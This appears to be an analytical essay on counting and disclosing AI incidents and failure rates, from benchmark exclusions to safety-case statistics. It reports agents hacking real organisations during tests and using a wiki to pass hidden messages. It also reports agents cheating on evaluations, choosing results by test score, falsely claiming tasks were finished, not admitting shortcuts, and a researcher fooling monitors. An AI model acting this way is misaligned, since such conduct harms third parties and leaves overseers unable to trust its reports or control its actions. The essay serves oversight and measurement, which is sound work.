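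The same publication reported that the new model met OpenAI's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. It would be wrong to apply the 9% failure rate to all 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test and warned that the error rates were not typical of ordinary use.

OpenAI also cautioned that rare conversations are hard to count. If 0.05% of users belonged in a category, and a detector found all of them but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, the measured share would be 0.15%. Publishing the estimates was still more informative than reporting only the 65% improvement.

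### Tasks left out of a benchmark

A benchmark score is a rate too, with the number of tasks as its denominator. SWE-bench Verified measures how many of 500 real software problems a model can fix. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025, it left out 23 problems that would not run on its computers and reported a score of 54.6%. It disclosed that counting those 23 as failures would lower the score to 52.1%.

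OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 74.9% of a fixed subset of 477 problems from a 500-problem benchmark. Its score on all 500 would be 71.5% if it failed the other 23 and 76.1% if it solved them. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* reported 74.5% on the full 500 and noted the difference in problem sets. GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 15 of the 23 omitted problems to match that score, so its 0.4-point lead was uncertain.

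Such exclusions may affect scores much less than the worst case suggests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research organisation runs the test of that name, leaving out 16 problems. The omission could change a score by up to 3.2 percentage points, but it lowered GPT-5 Mini's by only 0.1, from 59.9% to 59.8%. Excluding tasks because of a technical fault also gives a developer less opportunity to inflate its model's score than choosing exclusions after seeing the answers, particularly if the fault removes the same tasks for every model.

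OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The company's reviewers examined 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Leading models had also seen some of the problems or solutions during training. Restoring the 23 missing problems would make two scores more comparable, but would not correct either of these larger faults.

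### Counts in incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents usually have no denominator. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 1,600 incidents from a database that relies on submissions from the public and experts. Its introduction says that AI incidents are on the rise, but warns that voluntary reporting causes sampling bias and that trends are only indicative.

The number of incidents in such a database is the product of three quantities:

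recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × share reported

Suppose AI use triples in a year, the rate of incidents per use halves, and press attention doubles the share of incidents that people report. The database will contain three times as many new incidents as the year before (3 × ½ × 2), even though each use is half as risky. The total number of incidents, reported or not, will have risen by half. An incident count can therefore be useful to someone planning help for victims even when it is a poor guide to whether the technology is becoming safer.

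An incident database can show that a type of harm has occurred, and may show how. To turn its counts into rates, its operators would need data on how much the systems are used, which developers and their customers mostly hold. The operators would also need to estimate the share of incidents that are reported, since dividing by usage does not account for unreported incidents.

### What a usable rate includes

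A usable rate needs a definition of the event, a unit of exposure, a list of exclusions, a period and a confidence interval. The table lists them for the IIHS study and for a hypothetical record of a coding agent.

| | Waymo in the IIHS study | Invented coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Crash that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, regardless of fault | Run in which the agent deleted a file without permission |
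| Exposure | About 50 million driverless miles | 40,000 runs on customers' projects |
| Exclusions | Crashes on private property, among others | 310 runs that customers cancelled |
| Period | July 2021 to December 2024 | March 2026 |
| Count and rate | 64, or 1.28 per million miles | 12, or 0.30 per 1,000 runs |
| 95% interval | 0.99 to 1.63 | 0.16 to 0.52 |

A reader could not tell from the interval, for instance, that the agent had deleted files in many of the cancelled runs, so the developer should also report how many failures it found among the excluded runs. To compare two agents, a reader would need the same information about both, and evidence that customers gave them similar work.

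## Which incidents are found and disclosed

Even with the right denominator, a failure rate will be too low if the developer never found some of the failures. For an incident to become public, someone has to examine the log of the run in which it happened, recognise the problem, judge it reportable and publish it. So

disclosed incidents = true incidents × e × c × j × p

Here e is the share of incidents whose logs someone examines, and c is the share of those incidents that the reviewers recognise. The developer judges a share j of the recognised incidents reportable, and publishes a share p of those.

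Suppose a developer has 40 incidents in a year, examines the logs of half of them, recognises 80% of those, judges half of the recognised ones reportable and publishes all of these. It will disclose 8 incidents. If it examined every log the next year, it would disclose 16, even if its systems were no more dangerous.

The share e is a share of incidents, not of logs. If 90% of incidents happen in the 1% of runs that have internet access, a developer that reads only those runs has an e of 90%, while one that reads only the other 99% has an e of 10%. The number of logs a developer has searched is therefore a poor guide to how many incidents it has missed.

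### From Hugging Face to a fourth Claude incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day.

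An OpenAI team had seen related activity in late May, nearly eight weeks before the alert. The leaders who handled an earlier security incident on July 5 did not know how significant it was. In the formula's terms, someone had examined the evidence, but the company had not recognised it.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on July 30, 2026, covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Within a day of starting, reviewers had found three incidents across six runs, and four of those runs involved the same organisation. In each incident, Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during an exercise that should have had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had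 known that the connection was open.

By then, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the review, these incidents might never have become public. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally checked only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests had run.

OpenAI also depended on others to find some of its incidents. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported two more incidents, both from outside tests of its models. It had learned of one from Irregular and of the other from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

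Later in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, which is investigating the incidents with wide access to records and staff. The incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It was in a set of transcripts of runs with internet access that Anthropic's first search had missed. Anthropic disclosed it publicly on September 9, about eight months after it happened, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

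Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents, in seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic had already found the fourth incident in the batch it had previously overlooked, although the headline of SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* could suggest that the larger search first uncovered it.

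Finding the four incidents again is weak evidence that the wider search worked. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so this result alone can't rule out a search that misses nearly half. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like, so it may have been better at finding them than at finding unfamiliar ones.

METR (2026) wrote on August 31 that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. Anthropic missed an incident because nobody had thought to include the relevant transcripts in its scan, which is a reason to treat any first scan as provisional.

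### Runs with open internet access

The incidents could happen only in runs where the model could reach the internet, so the natural denominator for an incident rate is the number of such runs. Neither of Anthropic's totals gives that number. The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, a larger group than the runs in which it had access, and left out a batch of runs that had access. The 481 million transcripts included training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of subagents (helpers to which an agent delegates work). Most of these provide no evidence of how Claude behaves in a hacking test with internet access.

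| Search or test | Runs with incidents | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, September | 7 | about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |

Anthropic's apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,900 between July and September, even though it had found another incident. The rate would be 1 in 2,000 if 14,000 runs actually had open access, or 1 in 200 if only 1,400 did.

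The last row comes from a hacking test for which the total number of runs is known. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system on which agents were taking the test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers all 122 runs, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21%, and the other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

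With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 is about 10% to 36%. This range is probably too narrow, because some agents found and reused material that earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent. The 21% also cannot be applied to hacking tests in general, because some of AISI's instructions were faulty and led the agent to conclude it could not solve the task within the rules, which may have made it more likely to look elsewhere. AISI also counted any unsanctioned action, whereas Anthropic counted unauthorised access to real systems.

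The two organisations also grouped their cases differently. AISI described ten runs and 19 actions as one incident, while Anthropic described seven runs as four incidents. A database of incidents would show four for Anthropic's tests and one for AISI's, even though AISI had more runs in which something went wrong.

An artificial test can measure how a model behaves in a particular situation over a known number of attempts. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic was cautious about how far these results apply to the real world. Still, they show how behavior found in one in millions of transcripts could be common in the few runs where the opportunity arises.

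### What counts as an incident

After recognising a case, a developer still has to decide whether it is reportable. In September 2026, OpenAI was criticised for not reporting a case. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI's agents had used the wiki as a message board and that the company had stayed quiet about it for weeks.

According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach went through the usual process for security incidents because it had affected the security of two companies. The wiki activity looked to OpenAI like another example of misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that its developer doesn't want. OpenAI had already described such behaviour in research and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6.

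This distinction makes some sense, because a company that announced every odd action by an agent would make the serious cases hard to find. But describing a type of behaviour tells readers only that it can happen. They would need the individual cases, or at least a count, to know how often it happens, and the owner of an affected website needs to know about the case involving that site. OpenAI accepted that the existing practice was inadequate, writing that it was "past time" to define when and how to share misalignment incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

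Outsiders meanwhile produced their own counts. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) described six independent investigations, which pointed to more than ten previously undisclosed websites that the agents had used to communicate. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reported that the firm Asymmetric Security had found 55 sites from which OpenAI's agents had accessed data, most of it public. We can't add these figures together, since the investigators counted different things and some sites may appear in both. Neither figure establishes that OpenAI concealed break-ins, and Reuters noted that using the websites to communicate did not amount to hacking.

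A developer can also change how it classifies an incident. In July, Anthropic called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It withdrew that explanation in September because it decided it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task and had pursued the task recklessly. Someone counting alignment failures in August might have recorded none of these incidents, but would have recorded all three a month later.

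In July, Anthropic was also somewhat reassured by its newest model, which stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. In September, researchers restarted that run from several points, and on most attempts the model kept attacking. The first report had described the run accurately, but one run was too little evidence that newer models behave better.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody found

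Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half the fish in the lake. The method is called capture-recapture, and two reviews of the same logs can serve as the two catches. If the first review finds n₁ incidents, the second finds n₂, and m are in both, then

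estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first review finds 12 incidents and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second review found half of the first review's 12 incidents, so it seems to catch about half of all incidents. If its 10 incidents are about half of the total, the total is about 20. Together the reviews found 16 different incidents, so about four are still missing. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and a 95% interval would run from 16 to about 25.

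The formula works only if finding an incident in one review doesn't change its chance of being found in the other. The most serious problem is that some incidents may be hard for anyone to see. Suppose there are 40 incidents, of which 20 leave obvious traces and 20 don't. Both reviews can find only the obvious ones, so they could easily produce the same 12, 10 and 6. The formula would still give 20, half the true number.

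Shared information has a similar effect. If the second team receives the first team's list, confirms all 12 incidents and adds two of its own, the estimate is 12 × 14 / 12 = 14, which implies that nothing is left to find. The estimate is too high when the teams search mostly different logs. If they found 12 and 10 incidents with only one in common, it would be 12 × 10 / 1 = 120.

The formula can be misleading for Anthropic's two searches because they were not independent. Anthropic ran both, and designed the second after seeing the results of the first. The first search found three incidents and the second found four, including the same three, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean Anthropic had missed nothing.

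The investigations of OpenAI's agents would be no better suited to the method. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) describes one review by OpenAI and another by Transluce, an AI research lab. Both found activity on government websites, but Transluce had passed some of its findings to OpenAI, so the reviews were not independent. Transluce also found activity that it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI's agents, so nobody can say whether those incidents belong in the total.

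A developer could make a better comparison by giving two teams the same logs, keeping them from seeing each other's results, and having them use different methods, such as searching network records and reading transcripts. It could also plant artificial incidents in the logs to see how many each team finds. If a team finds 15 of 20 planted incidents, its detection probability is about 75%, as long as the planted incidents are as hard to find as the real ones.

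### Laws that require reports

The laws and codes on AI incidents mainly affect the last two steps, deciding whether a case is reportable and passing it on. The European code of practice sets deadlines by type of harm. California's Senate Bill 53 has its own definitions and deadlines, as does New York's RAISE Act, which was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. The table compares these rules with the confidential scheme for American aviation.

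| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; deaths; other serious harm | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
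| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents, on a model close to California's | 72 hours | The state |
| US aviation's confidential scheme | Any safety concern; reporting is voluntary | 10 days, to qualify for protection from penalties | NASA |

Which incidents are disclosed depends heavily on how they are defined. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's law involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's four incidents would probably not qualify, because they caused no known injuries and the company found no attempt to conceal anything. OpenAI's incident is harder to classify, because its agents got around the controls meant to contain them.

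Europe's definition is broader but also leaves gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit cleanly into either category.

A short reporting deadline doesn't help if nobody has found the incident. New York's 72-hour period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so for Anthropic's January incident it would have started in August at the earliest. The European code covers detection slightly more, calling for companies to look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases. None of these rules specifies what share of its test transcripts a developer should examine.

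### Why aviation's reports cannot give rates

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, started a scheme in 1975, but people were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over as a neutral party. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its public database. The FAA generally does not penalize an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or people the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

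The scheme has collected more than two million reports and has warned airlines and regulators about many hazards. NASA cautions that the number of reports can't show how common a problem is. People choose whether to report, nobody verifies most of what they write, and several people may report the same event. The promise of protection also affects which events people report. Pilots have a stronger reason to file when they flew at the wrong altitude and think a controller noticed than when they saw a confusing taxiway sign and would be reporting it only out of duty.

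In the formula, the confidential scheme raises the share of recognised events that people report, but nobody knows by how much. Aviation accident rates instead come from dividing the number of accidents, which airlines must report and cannot easily hide, by the flight hours that authorities collect. An AI version of the scheme could help developers learn from one another's failures, but it would not provide the rates that safety comparisons need.

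### Cruise's report of a crash

A developer can report an incident on time and still leave out the most important part. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first reports to the road-safety regulator NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging. The crash was still in the regulator's database, so the count of crashes was correct. But anyone using the reports to judge how Cruise's cars behaved after a crash would have missed the most important evidence.

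Lawyers from Quinn Emanuel, whom Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before staff met regulators the next day. Staff had planned to show officials a video of the crash without describing it. Connection problems may have stopped some officials from seeing the whole video, and no one from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The lawyers criticised Cruise even though it was paying them, but they blamed poor judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive them.

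The legal consequences mainly concerned what Cruise had left out. In September 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, saying that the company had misrepresented its technology's safety and that the cars were unsafe. Cruise disputed this account and said it had shown the department the full video.

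### Whether disclosure punishes those who look hardest

Developers can object that publishing incident counts rewards companies that don't look for incidents. A company that examines fewer of its logs than an equally safe rival will publish fewer incidents and look safer, and regulators will have fewer of its cases to investigate.

Recent events partly support this objection. Stanciuc (2026) reported on December 6, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the EU could open investigations of the two companies that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of their yearly sales. The investigations would concern agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Both companies had published accounts of their part in this, but a rival that had never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to publish.

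However, silence did not protect OpenAI in the case of the wiki. Outsiders found the traces on public websites, and coverage of the incident also addressed the company's delay in disclosing them. OpenAI's disclosure in July also did not deter its competitor Anthropic, which began its own search two days later and urged other developers to do the same.

A developer's risk in staying silent depends on who else could find the incident. Hugging Face discovered its intrusion without OpenAI's help, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. Anthropic probably could have kept its incidents secret, since the first two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Fear of punishment does the most harm in cases like Anthropic's, where no one else is likely to report the incident.

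Complete immunity for reported incidents would go too far, because a developer could escape responsibility for careless testing by reporting its results. Aviation excludes accidents and crimes from immunity, which is a reasonable compromise. Regulators can also punish concealment more severely than the incident itself, as they did with Cruise, but this works only if they learn what the company left out.

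The objection that disclosure makes developers who search harder look worse is a better argument against ranking developers by their incident counts than against disclosing incidents. If each developer also published which runs it searched, how many of those could have produced an incident, and how many planted incidents its reviewers caught, readers could see which developers searched hardest. A regulator could also require every developer to search all its high-risk tests to the same standard, so that none could improve its record by searching less.

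## When AI systems report on their own work

People rarely read an agent's full log if there is a summary, and the agent usually writes the summary. The agent may have taken thousands of actions, so it has to leave most of them out. It chooses which attempts to mention, and it may count a shortcut as a success. If a developer calculates a success rate from such summaries, these choices affect the rate even if the developer omits nothing.

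### False summaries and selective ones

Suppose a customer asks an agent to make a program faster. The agent tries 20 changes that have no real effect, but timings vary by chance and one change appears to save 4%. The agent reports that the program passed all its tests and ran 4% faster with the change in a timed comparison. If the agent never ran the tests, anyone who checks the log can see that the first claim is false. The same check would confirm the second claim, which is true but misleading because the agent didn't mention the other 19 timings. If each useless change has a 5% chance of appearing to help, the chance that at least one of 20 does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

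Either fault can occur without any intent to deceive. For example, an agent may lose access to its early attempts once a run exceeds the amount of text its model can process.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gives examples of selective summaries. Agents wrote five research papers, and a reviewer reran the work behind each first draft and reproduced the reported numbers every time. But one abstract led with the largest of four estimates, and the agent had left out planned conditions that gave different results. In another project, scrambled inputs produced changes as large as the real ones did. The agent had written a rule in advance for qualifying its claims but did not apply it in the abstract. After the review, the agents restored the missing conditions and conceded that the second result "was not established", but nobody reviewed the final versions.

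### Research agents that report their best runs

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two open-source systems that carry out machine learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. Human researchers are supposed to choose between methods using training and validation data, and use a separate test set only once, at the end. If they choose by test score, the winner's score will be too high, for the same reason that the best of several safety scores is too high.

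The team collected 20 projects from each system and took five candidate experiments from each project, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate in training and validation had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidates. The table shows how often each system chose the best and worst candidates in 200 trials per condition.

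| Candidate's rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The test scores clearly influenced both systems, and influenced The AI Scientist v2 much more. The experiment does not show how much this inflates the results in their papers, which depends on how many candidates there are and how noisy the test is. Both systems choose among candidates as a built-in step, so their developers could fix the problem by hiding the test scores until the end.

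Some of the systems' other choices were careless but did not favour better-looking results. Agent Laboratory usually picked the first four datasets on the list, whatever their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2, however, favoured easy datasets when it could see the best previous scores, choosing the easiest group 47% of the time, compared with 18% when it could not see them. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately picked measures of success that made its results look better.

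Undisclosed changes to the data had a more obvious effect. The team had mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a sound method could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had often replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or data it generated, and its papers did not always mention this.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes selection on a larger scale in a newer test, Owen's InnovationEval. Agents trained nearly identical models many times and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. Removing the selection that broke the task's rules left little of the claimed improvement.

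Choosing the best copy of a model separately for each dataset inflates the results more than choosing one copy for all of them. Suppose an agent trains the same model 20 times and tests each copy on five datasets, and each score varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best copy for each dataset will score on average 1.87 points too high. The copy with the best average over all five will score on average 1.87 / √5 = 0.84 points too high, because its lucky and unlucky scores partly cancel out.

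Not every study has found this behaviour. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed every call to the model and all the code behind two papers written by agents, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, although seven of 11 people had expected the agent to cherry-pick. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results, which some collaborators thought they had settled on too early. The review was unusually thorough but covered only two papers. By contrast, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) covered three leading agents in 13 areas of computer science and found that they routinely failed to report their experiments faithfully.

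### Claims to have finished

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test of agents on 97 complete scientific workflows. In one set-up, which used ten different models, 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. The agents may have believed it, but a developer that relied on these messages would greatly overestimate their success. If s is the true success rate, h is the share of failures that agents report as successes, and they report every real success, then

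reported success rate = s + h × (1 − s)

The best agents in the test finished 20 of the 97 workflows. If the true success rate (s) were 20% and agents reported 75% of their failures as successes (h), the reported success rate would be 80%, and only a quarter of the reported successes would be real. The reported rate would also reflect only a small part of any improvement. If the true rate doubled to 40%, the reported rate would rise only to 85%.

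An agent's claims about its own work can be worthless as evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but a check confirmed none of them. The gap between claimed and confirmed successes disappeared when the researchers built verification into the system instead of relying on instructions to the agent.

### Shortcuts counted as successes

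AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* calls it cheating when a model reaches its goal by a route the task was not meant to allow, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. AISI looked for cheating in tests where models had to find a hidden code by hacking simulated systems within set rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, across 475 runs per model, the share with cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures for attempts, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some.

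AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They did not reliably admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some described the action accurately but said the rules allowed it, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

Even if an agent rarely cheats, cheating can account for many of its successes on hard tasks. Suppose an agent honestly solves 80% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones, and cheats to pass another 5% of each. Cheating then accounts for about 6% of its successes on easy tasks but half of those on hard ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises its Frontier Risk Report on agents at four AI companies, says that some apparently successful runs on long tasks involved cheating, such as hacking the test. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped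 their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mentions more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating in its own tests. The page lists 44 incidents from those tests, company documents and private reports. In 25, an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. In none did an agent effectively erase evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That is true of the listed incidents, but an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would probably not be listed. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

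Whether a shortcut is cheating can depend on how the task is worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model was told that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the program in its final message. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, the model did not use the program in any of five games. Hoang argues that the original wording left room for using tools. This is a fair objection to calling the games cheating, but the omission still matters because anyone reading only the results would overestimate how well the model plays chess.

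Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. A developer that counted only completed tasks would record this as a success.

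Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so Gemini 4 Neon's 8% could in principle mean that it always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. A customer whose work resembled those two would see a much higher rate. The results also can't be compared directly with AISI's, because the tasks and definitions differ.

### When admissions become rarer

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can search it for shortcuts that the final summary leaves out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts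 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model discussed cheating at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. Google did not use the run for any product.

If we treat the 26% increase as an increase in the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The model mentioned 89 of the original 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer that counted only admissions would have recorded about 10% fewer shortcuts when the actual number had risen by 26%.

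Fewer admissions can mean that an AI system failed less often or that it admitted a smaller share of its failures, and the admissions alone can't show which. In a related case, Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its hacking incidents because it had relied too heavily on its models' own statements. Still, METR concluded that monitoring written reasoning was likely to work for the most advanced models it studied in early 2026, because they depended on that reasoning for hard tasks.

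### Scoring the work from complete logs

The obvious correction is to have software log every action and to calculate the outcome from that log instead of the agent's summary. Luo and colleagues tested how much logs help by asking an AI auditor to look for four faults in research projects, half of which had the fault in question. With the finished paper alone, the auditor was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Adding the logs and code raised this to 74%. The auditor then found 67% of the cases of selective reporting, up from 32%, but also wrongly flagged 27% of the projects without this fault.

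False alarms would be a bigger problem if the fault were less common. If 100 of 1,000 projects reported selectively, this auditor would correctly flag 67 of them and wrongly flag 243 of the other 900, so nearly four in five of its flags would be wrong. The researchers added some of the faults themselves, and their method may miss faults that leave no trace in the logs.

Agents might also interfere with monitoring. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which stood in for a model's reasoning.

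Counting every attempt would correct the claim about the faster program, since the customer would see one apparent success in 20 attempts. But someone has to define what counts as an attempt, because an agent could make informal trials before its first official run or write off a poor run as a technical fault. The developer can set this rule before the work starts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) includes setting rules in advance in its case for preregistering studies of agents. The developer can also time the winning change again to check whether the result was luck.

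When agents work in teams, many of their successful attempts may be copies of the same shortcut. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

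A separate scorer can stop an agent from deciding whether its own work succeeded, but only if the scorer checks more than the agent can prepare for. In Vaid's experiments, when agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, a third of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen others do so. Hidden tests make cheating harder. If the scorer is another AI model, it may be biased. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites audits in which automated reviewers overrated papers written by language models and marked down critical statements and warnings about risks. Such a reviewer could give an agent a better score for leaving out its failures.

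Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating. Efroni therefore builds shortcuts into the tasks and uses software to detect when an agent takes one. This gives a reliable count for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find others.

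## Past performance as evidence in safety cases

Developers use counts of failures from tests, incident searches and agents' logs to argue that a model is safe enough to release. In a typical safety case, the developer starts from a record of a large number of uses in which a model or its predecessors caused no serious harm. The developer infers that the chance of harm per use was low and expects it to stay low for the new model. The estimate is unreliable if failures are missing from the record, and even a reliable estimate may not hold for a new model that differs from the old one in important ways.

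### The rule of three

Suppose a developer has recorded no failures in n independent trials, each with the same chance p of failure. A clean record then has a probability of (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

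upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. This bound comes from the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. But this treats the prompts as independent, and many test prompts are variations on a few templates. If the prompts came in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same family, they would carry about as much information as 520 / (1 + 24 × 0.1) = 153 independent prompts, and the bound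 would rise to about 2%.

### When some failures go unrecorded

The rule of three also assumes that every failure enters the record. If a failure does so only with probability d, each trial adds a failure to the record with probability p × d. Replacing p with p × d in the derivation gives

upper bound on p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

The table shows the bound for a clean record of 10,000 trials.

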